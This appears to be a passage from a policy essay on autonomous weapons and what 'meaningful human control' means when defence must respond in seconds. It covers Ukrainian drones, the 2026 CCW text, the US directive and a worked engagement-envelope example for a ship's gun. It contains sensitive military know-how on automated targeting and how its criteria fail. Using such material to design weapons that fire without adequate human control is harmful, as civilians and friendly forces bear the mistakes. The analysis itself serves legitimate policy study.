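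American forces seem to have faced a similar pressure in the 2026 war with Iran. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that the Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's model Claude, helped generate and rank targets at a pace inconceivable five years earlier. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg investigation that found staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets within days, work that had taken weeks or months in earlier wars. Because the targets came from a library of fixed sites, such as buildings, airfields and bases, the deadline presumably came from the campaign plan. The quoted findings do not establish that AI caused the Minab school bombing.

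Chris Cole, the director of Drone Wars UK, told Computer Weekly that speeding up targeting decisions "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". "Inevitably" is too strong, because software that sorts data faster could leave analysts more time for each target unless their superiors responded by asking for more targets, as they did in the Gaza accounts.

### Three reasons for autonomy in Ukraine

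Ukraine's use of autonomy does not fit neatly under either kind of shortage. Its Avengers software searches drone and camera footage and can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to the first Cipher Brief piece. Humans still validate the targets and allocate the munitions. At that rate, a single analyst would be overwhelmed, with a new target every 50 seconds, day and night, but ten analysts on duty would have more than eight minutes for each. The shortage therefore depends on staffing, and many of Ukraine's frontline units have only 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength.

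Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, destroys Russian drones in the air without a human approving each interception. The same piece argues that in a saturation attack, waiting for approval could lead to more deaths than letting a supervised machine fire under rules set beforehand. It gives no figures, but the hostile-share calculation supports the argument. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights in 2022, so there are few airliners an interceptor could hit by mistake, although Ukrainian aircraft and drones remain at risk. Operators have little time per target because many drones arrive at once, and more operators would help if Ukraine had them.

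Russian jamming can cut the link between an attack drone and its pilot, and some Ukrainian drones then choose their own targets, Semafor reports. The Saker Scout uses computer vision to find and strike 47 preset categories of military equipment, as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times. An operator who has lost contact can't approve a strike however much time there is, so these drones provide evidence about jamming but little about human reaction time.

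An accident on 7 May 2026 illustrates the danger. Two Ukrainian drones heading for a Russian oil facility struck one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military was considering whether the drones had instead locked on to the wrong facility by themselves, possibly after being confused by jamming, which is also what makes autonomy useful.

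### From defence to attack

Heins thinks the step from defence to attack is small, because both need the same sensing and decision-making. A swarm of drones that guards the approaches to an aircraft carrier could, he writes, disrupt an enemy carrier's flight deck with "minimal reprogramming". He may be right about the engineering, but the argument for automating defence relies on two conditions that usually don't hold for an attacker.

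A defender has to act before a deadline set by the enemy, whereas an attacker can usually wait, look again or cancel the strike. A missile flying fast and straight at a ship is also much easier to identify than a building or a person on a street. In the formula, an attacker therefore usually has a smaller chance of being late and a larger share of harmless targets, and both favour requiring human approval.

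In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little for them to misidentify. But he doubts that a computer can tell whether a child crouching by the road on a war-torn street is playing, hiding or planting a bomb.

Ramos gives an example from Afghanistan in 2009, when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that an enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions in the reports might have prevented the mistake, but he would leave the decision with a person. Because a human made the mistake, the incident supports giving commanders better information more clearly than it shows that people judge better than machines.

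An attack also raises policy questions that a captain shooting down an incoming missile doesn't face. Summers describes how British targeting doctrine separates the legal adviser's question of whether forces could lawfully strike a target from the policy adviser's question of whether they should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or turn a community against the troops who need its help.

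Some attacks have deadlines. A mobile missile launcher may drive away within minutes, and a drone may have to strike before its battery runs out. Against such targets, human approval can be as likely to come too late as it is in defence. Whether an automatic attack is justified still depends on how many harmless vehicles resemble the launcher and how bad it would be to lose the opportunity. An army that loses track of a launcher may be able to find it again, but that could be too late if the launcher is about to fire.

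Heins would manage the added risk by treating machines the way officers treat trained subordinates, who know the commander's intent and act on it when they can't ask. He considers it an advantage that machines of one type all perform at the same level and that engineers can correct them all at once. Because the machines are alike, a flaw in their criteria would also affect all of them until somebody noticed it. Heins also recommends supporting a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, so he is less committed to automatic attack than his argument suggests.

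### Whether opponents' automation shortens the time

The evidence that opponents are removing people from decisions is mixed. Heins cites Russia's 2017 declaration that it would disregard a UN ban, and China's move from calling for a ban in 2016 to advocating "responsible use". These positions are reasons to expect automation, but they do not establish how either country would use it. Russia's Lancet drones may already attack autonomously, but the Financial Times notes that the extent of human involvement is unclear.

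If opponents do automate, whether a defender must follow depends on whether their automation leaves the defender less time, and often it doesn't. A missile travelling at 800 metres per second takes the same time to arrive whether a computer or a general ordered the launch. The defender would have less time to decide only if automation let the opponent launch more missiles together, coordinate them better or react to what the defender does.

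Large numbers don't require an autonomous attacker either. Heins describes thirteen drones that attacked two Russian bases in Syria in January 2018. The defenders stopped the attack, but three drones exploded when they hit the ground. He calculates that 1,300 drones would have produced 300 explosions. The scaling is rough, because a drone that explodes on the ground may not have hit a target. But 1,300 drones would leave the defenders less time for each one, even if each one only flew to coordinates a person had typed in.

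The competition premise is strongest where two machines respond to each other's moves, as when an interceptor pursues a dodging drone or software attacks a network that other software is defending. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited in the second Cipher Brief piece, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack exploiting it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. Faster attacks leave defenders less time to repair flaws. Defenders can also undo many mistaken repairs, which makes automation more acceptable here than in a weapon that kills.

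Heins's historical analogy is weaker. He compares officers who insist on staying in the loop with European commanders who ignored the machine gun before the First World War. Those commanders were slow to understand a new weapon, but a machine gun has a gunner who decides when to fire. The comparison is a good reason to study autonomous weapons, but it is little help in deciding who should control them.

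### Escalation at machine speed

If both sides remove human approval because each expects the other to, they may end up less safe. Michael Horowitz examined this possibility in "When Speed Kills" (2019). A government that fears losing a war very quickly has more reason to strike first, or to give machines authority in advance. Because autonomy depends on software, rivals also can't easily see how much of it each other's weapons have, so they may assume the worst. Horowitz had no war between autonomous forces to study, so he reasoned from deterrence theory and military history, and he stressed how uncertain the effects were.

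Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, used a wargame to explore a similar danger in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Players represented the countries involved in a future crisis in East Asia and commanded forces that could operate at different levels of autonomy. They changed those levels partly to signal resolve, and the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that nobody intended.

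The wargame shows how such escalation could happen, but a single game can't show how likely it is. The players did not face the consequences that real leaders would. No real autonomous weapons took part, so the outcome depended on the designers' assumptions about how such weapons would behave. The game might have ended differently with another scenario or a rule that made the machines pause.

Supporters of automation can answer that a slow defence also invites attack. Heins appeals to deterrence by denial, in which a defender discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. An enemy will be more tempted to launch a large salvo if it knows that the captain must approve every shot and will be too slow to stop them all. An automatic defence that could stop the whole salvo would remove that temptation, and might give leaders the confidence to wait in a crisis instead of striking first.

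Both arguments can be right because they concern different kinds of automatic action. Shooting down an incoming missile kills nobody if the identification is correct. Firing back automatically at the ship or base that launched it would kill people and give the enemy a new reason to respond. The argument from deterrence by denial supports automatic interception but not automatic retaliation. Interception and retaliation are hardest to separate when the incoming object might be a crewed aircraft, because a mistaken interception could itself start the escalation.

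## What "meaningful human control" means

Governments that let machines shoot down missiles usually still say people control the weapons. The best-known name for the standard behind this claim is "meaningful human control", which requires people to have real influence over a weapon's use of force and responsibility for it. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Philosophers and lawyers have since defined it in several ways, but governments have not agreed on a definition. For fast defensive weapons, the definitions differ most on whether a person must decide on every shot.

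### Control over individual attacks

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the article of a 1977 treaty that requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. British ministers had promised always to keep weapons under human control, and in an April 2013 paper the group asked what that meant in practice. It proposed a legal duty of meaningful human control over individual attacks. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude cases where a person presses a fire button simply in response to a computer prompt, with no understanding of the target.

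In a memorandum later that year, the group set three conditions for meaningful human control. The people who plan and carry out an attack must have enough information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person must start the attack by a deliberate act. Those who plan and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

None of this requires a decision about every shot, because an attack can contain many shots. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A captain who sees eight missiles coming and switches Phalanx to automatic has plausibly started one attack by a deliberate act, although the gun then selects its own targets. But leaving the gun in automatic for a week in case a threat appears is hardly a decision to attack. The 2013 wording gives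 no rule for where one attack ends and the next begins.

Article 36 later put more weight on limits. Its *Target profiles* (2020) would prohibit weapons that target people, that could change the conditions under which they fire, or whose firing conditions nobody can effectively understand. Users of all other systems would have to understand them, take responsibility for them, and control the time, duration and place of use. These requirements would rule out the week in automatic mode, or at least make the captain justify it.

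Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) also supported a description of autonomous weapons that includes those needing "only nominal human input after activation". By that description, a Patriot battery could count as autonomous if its operator approves whatever the computer recommends, even though the operator is formally in the loop.

### Timely judgement

Heather Roff, an American political scientist, and Richard Moyes, the director of Article 36, developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for UN delegates. They listed four elements: technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent; accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. In their account, control begins when engineers design the weapon and continues after the attack, when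 someone has to answer for it.

Roff and Moyes also explained why control should apply to individual attacks. The law requires people to make judgements about each attack. If a commander could treat a whole campaign as one attack, a single judgement at the start would cover everything a machine did for months. An attack therefore needs limits in space and time narrow enough that the commander's judgement still holds when the weapon fires. Within those limits, Roff and Moyes don't require a decision about every shot.

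"Timely intervention" could require that a person be able to save the particular target, or only that a person be able to stop the gun before it turns to the next one. Phalanx meets the first requirement against a slow aircraft, which leaves 48 seconds for a veto, but probably not against an object that leaves 6 seconds. It meets the second requirement in both cases.

The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2020) comes closer to something an inspector could measure. It lists factors a treaty could limit, including the time between a human's legal assessment and the weapon's use of force, the duration of operation, the size of the area and the types of target. It proposes no figures, and says that none of the factors is enough by itself. A single time limit would probably not work anyway, because an hour between the assessment and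 the shot may be harmless on an empty ocean but far too long beside an airport.

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, took a stricter line in a statement to the UN talks in 2014. A commander or operator would need full awareness of the target area, active involvement in the attack, enough time to deliberate about the target and the likely harm, and a quick way to abort. These conditions come close to requiring a decision about every shot, and a destroyer captain with nine seconds to respond might not meet them even when firing by hand. Two of the group's members, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), later proposed more flexible rules that would assign one of five levels of control according to the mission, the place and how the weapon works.

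### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the Delft University of Technology philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives the most developed theory. It starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's account of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a process that responds to reasons and that the person has made their own. The paper extends this account to processes that run partly through a machine and sets two conditions for control, called tracking and tracing.

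*Tracking* means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a destroyer's officers want their gun to destroy missiles and spare everything else, and the computer fires at anything that descends towards the ship faster than 200 metres per second. Against missiles, the gun does what the officers have reason to want. But if a friendly jet dives towards the ship at 220 metres per second, the officers have reason to hold fire and the gun shoots anyway, because its criteria don't distinguish the jet from a missile. In that situation, the gun fails to track their reasons. If engineers make it hold fire whenever it receives a valid IFF reply, it will track better, although still nobody will decide on individual shots.

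*Tracing* means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose the engineer who chose the 200-metre threshold knows that the gun would fire at a diving jet, but not that the ship will sail beside an aircraft carrier. The captain knows about the carrier but not the threshold. If the gun destroys a jet, tracing fails even though the captain ordered automatic mode, because neither of them knew about both the threshold and the carrier. Telling the captain about the threshold would be an easy way to fix this.

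Neither condition requires a human to decide on every shot, or even to have a veto. A human decision isn't sufficient either. The captain of USS Vincennes gave the order to fire, but his decision did not reflect the fact that the airliner was climbing.

The theory is better at explaining a failure than at certifying a weapon. Any gun that uses a handful of criteria will fail to track people's reasons in some situation, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give no number for how much failure is acceptable. If no friendly jet has ever approached a gun on the wrong path, the gun will appear to track those reasons perfectly. People's reasons may also conflict. A captain wants above all to save the ship, while the passengers of an airliner would want the captain to accept more risk to it.

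| Version | Main requirement | A human decision about every shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | An informed, deliberate start to each attack, and accountability | No, if one attack covers several shots |
| Committee for Robot Arms Control, 2014 | Full awareness, time to deliberate, a way to abort | Very nearly |
| Roff and Moyes, 2016 | Predictable technology, informed users, timely judgement, accountability | No, but the judgement must be close to the shots |
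| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018 | Tracking and tracing | No |

### What the law asks of a commander

The treaties on armed conflict don't mention meaningful human control. They impose duties on the people who plan an attack or decide on it, and Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) names the main ones. *Distinction* means attacking only military targets. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Feasible precautions* include verifying that the target is military, choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

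Suppose a gun defends a base next to a residential district from rockets. A rocket is plainly a military object, so distinction is easy as long as the identification is right. Proportionality is harder, because shells and debris may fall on the houses. No computer in these guns can compare that harm with the deaths a rocket would cause in the base. But an officer can make that comparison beforehand for a typical rocket, and can block the gun from firing in directions where the debris would land on a school.

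The word "feasible" makes the duty depend on the circumstances. The UN convention's protocol on incendiary weapons defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking into account all circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. The crew of Vincennes had about seven minutes, so someone could have rechecked the aircraft's altitude. A crew with 21.5 seconds can't send a radio warning and wait for an answer, so the law doesn't require it to.

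Having only seconds to act during an attack doesn't excuse anyone from taking precautions that were practicable earlier. A captain may have hours before an attack to obtain the schedule of civil flights, test the IFF equipment and decide where automatic mode would be too dangerous. So the shorter the engagement, the more of the legal duty a commander has to meet beforehand.

It is disputed how far in advance of firing a person can exercise control. SIPRI (2021), a Swedish peace research institute, treats when users must respect the rules as one of the main open issues. A careful decision to switch the weapon on could cover many shots, if that decision is enough. But if users must keep verifying targets until the gun fires, someone must be able to notice that an airliner has entered the area.

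The law also gives less protection than people often expect from human control. Its rules on distinction exist to protect civilians, so they would not have protected the crews of the British Tornado or the American jets that Patriot and USS Gettysburg shot down. A standard of control that only repeated the law would leave friendly fire to the armed forces' own rules.

### The American directive

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control". The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government explained in a 2018 paper for the UN talks that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The right level can differ between weapons, between uses of the same weapon, and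 between its functions. The judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and need not involve a person steering it or approving each shot.

Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use in the field. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, notes that the review has exemptions. One covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided they select only objects, not people, as targets. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this exemption closely, but a Patriot battery in automatic mode that guards a whole city fits it less clearly because the exemption is for local defence.

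The exemption removes the senior review, but the weapon still has to allow appropriate human judgement and comply with the law of war. For supervision, the directive requires only that an operator be able to end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and it does not define how much damage is unacceptable. This matches Scharre's description of the human as a fail-safe, who may lose the first friendly aircraft but save the second.

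The Pentagon's directive also doesn't prohibit any particular weapon, as Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version came out. Instead, it relies on tests, training and reviews that make a bad weapon less likely to reach a ship. These could improve safety more than a vague prohibition would, but they let the government that wants the weapon judge what is appropriate.

The January 2023 version of the directive was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the new version should treat the software-driven chain from sensor to shot as itself a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by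 Just Security in late July, calls only for tighter definitions. The deadline for the update was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, describes an autonomous weapon as one that triggers its own strike when its sensors match something to a general "target profile". The user doesn't choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. Phalanx in automatic mode fits this description.

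In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow others, but with limits on the types of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the situations in which they are used, for example only where there are no civilians. It also called for human supervision, so that someone could intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

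A ship's gun that fires at missiles far out at sea could meet nearly all of these requirements. Timely intervention is the difficult one, for the same reason as in Roff and Moyes. Trophy has more difficulty meeting the requirements because it works close to soldiers and sometimes civilians, and nobody can intervene in a third of a second.

The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon with the bus on its target list might strike it after the soldiers had left. Missile defence doesn't carry this risk, because a missile never returns to civilian use. The risk there is that the computer mistakes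 something else for a missile, which a list of permitted targets can't prevent. The rule would also allow automatic fire at military aircraft, which are military by nature but have people inside.

### The UN text of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) met formally for thirty days between 2024 and 2026 to work on elements for a possible agreement, and adopted them by consensus on 4 September 2026. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that all 128 member states had agreed.

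The human role was among the hardest parts of the talks. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, asked delegations whether people always need to exercise control while the weapon selects and engages a target, or whether in some situations they could exercise it indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and engages a target". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) expressed control partly as limits on targets, duration, area and the number of engagements, which a commander can set in advance.

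Some seemingly small changes to the drafts could matter. Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, notes that the chair moved human control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to these weapons. This makes it easier to argue that current law does not require human control. The phrase "human judgement and control" also became "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

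The chair explained other changes on 3 September, in the session recorded in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He had weakened one requirement because it is hard to ensure that people understand a weapon, and the draft now required that its use and effects "can be understood". This falls short of tracing, because a manual that explains the 200-metre threshold makes the gun understandable even if the captain has never read it.

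Phalanx appears to fall within the group's description of an autonomous weapon. The description excludes a weapon aimed at a particular group of targets that people have picked out, such as one formation of vehicles, but includes one that selects targets within a class, such as incoming anti-ship missiles. On the last day, the chair put on record that the description depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its purpose or main function, so a navy couldn't exclude its gun by calling it defensive.

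Governments immediately said they had conceded little. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the references to control set no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of use. It also said weapons may act within limits a person has authorised beforehand, including for self-protection. The following week, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

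"Meaningful" had by then become a campaigners' word. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its programme for the final week. The ICRC had praised the July draft for prohibiting weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, but criticised it for omitting a ban on targeting people and the restriction of targets to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC said that without these the text did too little about the specific risks of autonomous weapons.

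### Two more years

The elements then went to the CCW's review conference, held every five years, which met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Campaigners wanted the conference to order negotiations on a binding protocol within one year. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes one of the group's directors accusing some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule, under which any member can block a decision.

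The conference gave the expert group two years to draft an instrument. The group will also recommend what legal force the instrument should have, so it could be a binding protocol or a political declaration. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The report, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, adds that most countries wanted binding rules but the United States and Russia opposed them.

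The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before, as Anews reported. Existing law still applies, but there will be no agreed international answer before late 2028, if at all, on whether a navy may leave a gun in automatic mode for a week.

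### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, who compiled the catalogue of air defence systems, argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that armed forces have already been answering such questions through practice. As they automated air defence, operators came to supervise decisions that the computer had largely made. Armed forces treated this as normal, with little public debate. When diplomats now ask what level of control is appropriate, air defence practice has already set a low standard.

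Under Bode and Watts's own standard, the operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. They use several of the shoot-downs to show that operators often did not meet one or more of these conditions. They conclude that human control over specific targeting decisions has in many cases become close to meaningless, and that states should stop treating air defence as a harmless exception.

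The word "lowered" is the weakest part of the argument. The gunners who fired at kamikaze aircraft off Okinawa decided on each burst themselves, but they had poor means of telling friend from foe. They were more involved than a Phalanx crew, but did not necessarily have better control over whom they hit. The catalogue shows which functions armed forces have automated, but contains little about what operators do at the console.

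The United States and others reply that states have used these weapons lawfully for decades. The legal scholar Sari (2026) gives the example of Phalanx, in service since 1980. If the law forbade automatic engagement, governments would probably have objected by now. Instead, dozens of them have bought such weapons.

This is good evidence that the law, as states understand it, doesn't require a human decision about every shot. It is weaker evidence that the weapons' users have always met their duties, because most of the states that call the practice lawful own such weapons. Courts have had little chance to check. Iran sued the United States over Flight 655 at the International Court of Justice, but the two governments settled in 1996 before the judges ruled, and in any case a human had ordered that shot.

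Bode and Watts could accept that the practice is lawful and still be right that a supervisor with six seconds to veto an attack controls very little. The more important disagreement is over what the practice justifies in other settings. States accepted automatic fire from ships because the targets were mostly missiles, the area was small and few civilians were nearby. That record supports the use of other weapons under the same conditions, but not the use of a drone that searches a town for people.

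### When a definition amounts to a ban

If control required a person to deliberate about each target, Trophy would be illegal, and so would Phalanx and MANTIS in automatic operation. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre raised a broader version of this objection in a 2015 paper for CNAS, arguing that a definition most weapons in past wars would have failed does little to identify what is new about autonomy. The crew of a bomber over Germany in 1944, for example, often had a poor idea of where its bombs would land. Their own definition of meaningful human control requires that people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, that they know enough to judge that the action is lawful, and that the weapon's design is tested and its operators are properly trained.

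Strict definitions would also be hard to adopt, because the CCW works by consensus and any member that uses automatic air defences could block a text that outlawed them. A navy that obeyed such a text would expose its sailors to missiles it could otherwise stop, even where there were no civilians to protect.

The objection works against the strict 2014 wording and Marra and McNeil's idea of requiring approval for every shot, but it is much weaker against what most campaigners now propose. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others. Whether such a treaty would allow Phalanx depends on how it defines control, but the ICRC's limits on targets, area and duration would not rule Phalanx out.

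A definition can also be too loose. If each state may choose its own form of control, as Russia wants, or decide what level of judgement is appropriate, as the American directive allows, almost any weapon a government wants will pass. The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would at least stop some weapons that armies may want, such as a drone built to find and attack infantry by itself. It would not cover a gun that shoots only at missiles.

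## Human control when the response must be near-instant

When nobody has time to approve a shot, and perhaps not even to stop it, people can control a weapon only through what they decide beforehand. Robert Work, the deputy US defence secretary from 2014 to 2017, defends this kind of control in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). In his view, a person must deliberately decide to start any sequence that may end in lethal force, but the weapon may then finish the sequence alone, within limits of space and time that people have authorised. Work thinks requiring people to supervise every step would be unworkable. His example is an American bomb that releases 40 small warheads over a group of armoured vehicles. Each warhead finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators.

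The example only partly fits a defensive gun. Before anyone drops the bomb, somebody has found a particular group of vehicles and decided to attack it, but a captain may switch a gun to automatic when the radar shows nothing. The captain is giving a conditional order to destroy anything of a certain kind that arrives. How much control that gives depends on how well the condition distinguishes missiles from everything else that might appear.

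Work also describes a closer precedent, the American naval mine CAPTOR of 1979. It sat anchored in deep water, listened for submarines and released a homing torpedo at them without supervision. He considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low because of precautions people took in advance: they laid the mine where there was nothing civilian to hit, designed it to ignore surface ships, and told friendly submarine crews where the minefields were so they would keep away.

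The Pentagon was less confident about LOCAAS, a small missile designed to hunt for mobile launchers and attack whatever matched its library of targets. It could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or a larger area if the targets were closer. It worked in tests, but defence leaders never fielded it. They worried that the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially in larger or longer searches.

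### What people can decide beforehand

People set the engagement envelope, the limits within which a weapon may fire by itself. For example, a frigate's gun might be allowed to fire by itself for two hours at anything in a seaward sector that is below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres per second. People also decide who may activate the weapon and how it stops.

| Decision | On the example frigate | Who makes it |
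|---|---|---|
| Where the weapon is | At sea, covering a sector 120 degrees wide | The captain, under orders from the fleet |
| What it may fire at | Anything in the sector below 50 m and faster than 200 m/s | The captain, using settings that engineers provided |
| For how long | Two hours, then back to manual | The captain |
| Who switches it to automatic | The captain, or the officer on watch if the captain has delegated this | The captain |
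| What stops it | The override, an order to return to manual, or the end of the two hours | Whoever is on watch, unless the time runs out first |
| Who answers for it | The captain for the settings; engineers and testers for whether the gun obeys them | The navy and the government |

The last decision is the easiest to neglect because so many people contribute to the others. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an analysis for the US National Defense University, warns that responsibility becomes diffuse as machines select and attack targets more independently. A navy can reduce this problem by recording who chose each setting and what that person knew at the time.

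In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp argue that commanders cannot be held responsible for an errant weapon they cannot turn off. This is reasonable if the weapon keeps running against the commander's wishes, but it would go too far if it excused a captain who chose automatic mode knowing that nobody could stop a shot in time.

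### Testing the frigate's envelope

A gun that works like Phalanx shows a lock on its console at five miles (8 km) and opens fire at about two miles (3.2 km).

A sea-skimming missile flying 5 metres above the waves at 300 metres per second meets every condition for firing, so the gun fires. Nobody needs to look at this particular missile first, because nothing about it would make the captain want to hold fire.

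An airliner at 10,000 metres is far above the height limit, so the gun will not fire at it even if its transponder fails and the crew mistakes it for a fighter. But the envelope restricts only the gun, and the crew could still fire a missile at the airliner by hand, as the crew of USS Vincennes did.

A drone flying at 50 metres per second is too slow to trigger automatic fire. If the radar first detects it at 15 km, it is five minutes from the ship and almost four minutes from the gun's firing range. That is enough time to examine it with a camera, call other ships and decide. If thirty drones arrived together, one operator would have less than eight seconds for each. The captain could lower the minimum speed for automatic fire to 40 metres per second so that the gun would fire at the drones without the operator, but it would then also fire at friendly helicopters flying below 50 metres.

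The envelope fails when a friendly jet with a broken transponder returns to a nearby aircraft carrier, flying 40 metres up at 220 metres per second. The jet meets every condition for firing, so the gun will fire at it.

| Object | Meets the conditions? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Missile at 5 m, 300 m/s | Yes | The gun fires, as intended |
| Airliner at 10,000 m | No, too high | The gun holds fire, as intended |
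| Drone at 50 m/s, first seen at 15 km | No, too slow | The crew has nearly four minutes to decide |
| Friendly jet at 40 m, 220 m/s, no transponder | Yes | The gun fires at the jet unless someone stops it |

A sailor has about 22 seconds to stop the gun between the lock and the shot, which is long enough for someone who already suspects that the jet is friendly. But nothing on the display suggests that it is. The ship's radar, 20 metres above the water, could have detected the jet at about 44 km, roughly three minutes before the gun fires. The crew could use those minutes if the computer sounded an alert as soon as an unidentified track seemed likely to meet the conditions. If the alert comes only at the lock, most of that time has gone.

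The captain can also set a return corridor, a strip of the sector in which the gun is not allowed to fire by itself. A corridor 10 degrees wide would be about 560 metres across at the distance where the gun opens fire. If missiles were equally likely to come from anywhere in the 120-degree sector, one in twelve would come down the corridor, and the crew would have to fire at it by hand. An enemy who had watched the jets return could send every missile that way, so the navy would have to keep moving the corridor and make sure pilots already in the air knew about each change.

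Telling pilots to return above 300 metres would protect them without weakening the defence against sea-skimming missiles, but it would not help a pilot whose damaged jet could not climb.

The envelope can also leave the ship exposed. Some anti-ship missiles climb shortly before they dive on their target, and the gun would not fire at them while they were above 50 metres. A ballistic missile would spend almost its whole descent above that limit. The captain could raise the limit, but the envelope would then include more friendly aircraft. No setting of height and speed removes both dangers, so the captain has to decide which one matters more in these two hours.

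### Is prior approval too general?

Annett and Giordano describe how human judgement moves into design and authorisation as machines become more autonomous, which leaves people with less influence "at the moment it matters most". A critic could object that the captain approved a sector, a height and a speed but never considered the object that the gun destroyed, so nobody exercised judgement about that attack.

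One way to test the objection is to ask whether the captain would have decided differently after a good look at the target. The captain would almost certainly have made the same decision about the sea-skimming missile, because it carries nobody, there is no innocent reason for it to be there, and the next one will be the same in every way that matters. A judgement about all such missiles is therefore also a judgement about each one. The captain would certainly have decided differently about the friendly jet, so the approval did not amount to a judgement about the jet.

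The problem is therefore how much the objects inside the envelope differ from one another. In an order, "below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres per second" describes an anti-ship missile well in a sector where no friendly aircraft fly, but poorly near a carrier that is recovering its jets.

The objection also becomes stronger with time. Suppose an unexpected friendly aircraft meets the conditions once every 200 hours on average. The chance that at least one does so is about 1 per cent in two hours and 57 per cent in a week. If the captain simply renews the two-hour order all week, the risk is still 57 per cent. A short limit reduces the risk only if someone checks the flight schedule and the equipment before each renewal, and changes the settings or refuses to renew when something is wrong.

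Work would answer that a weapon meets the standard of human judgement if its attack is part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". This answer fits the bomb, because someone had decided to attack those vehicles. With the gun, the only decision to attack is a rule for something that may never happen. His answer works for the missile, which the rule describes well, but doesn't help with the jet.

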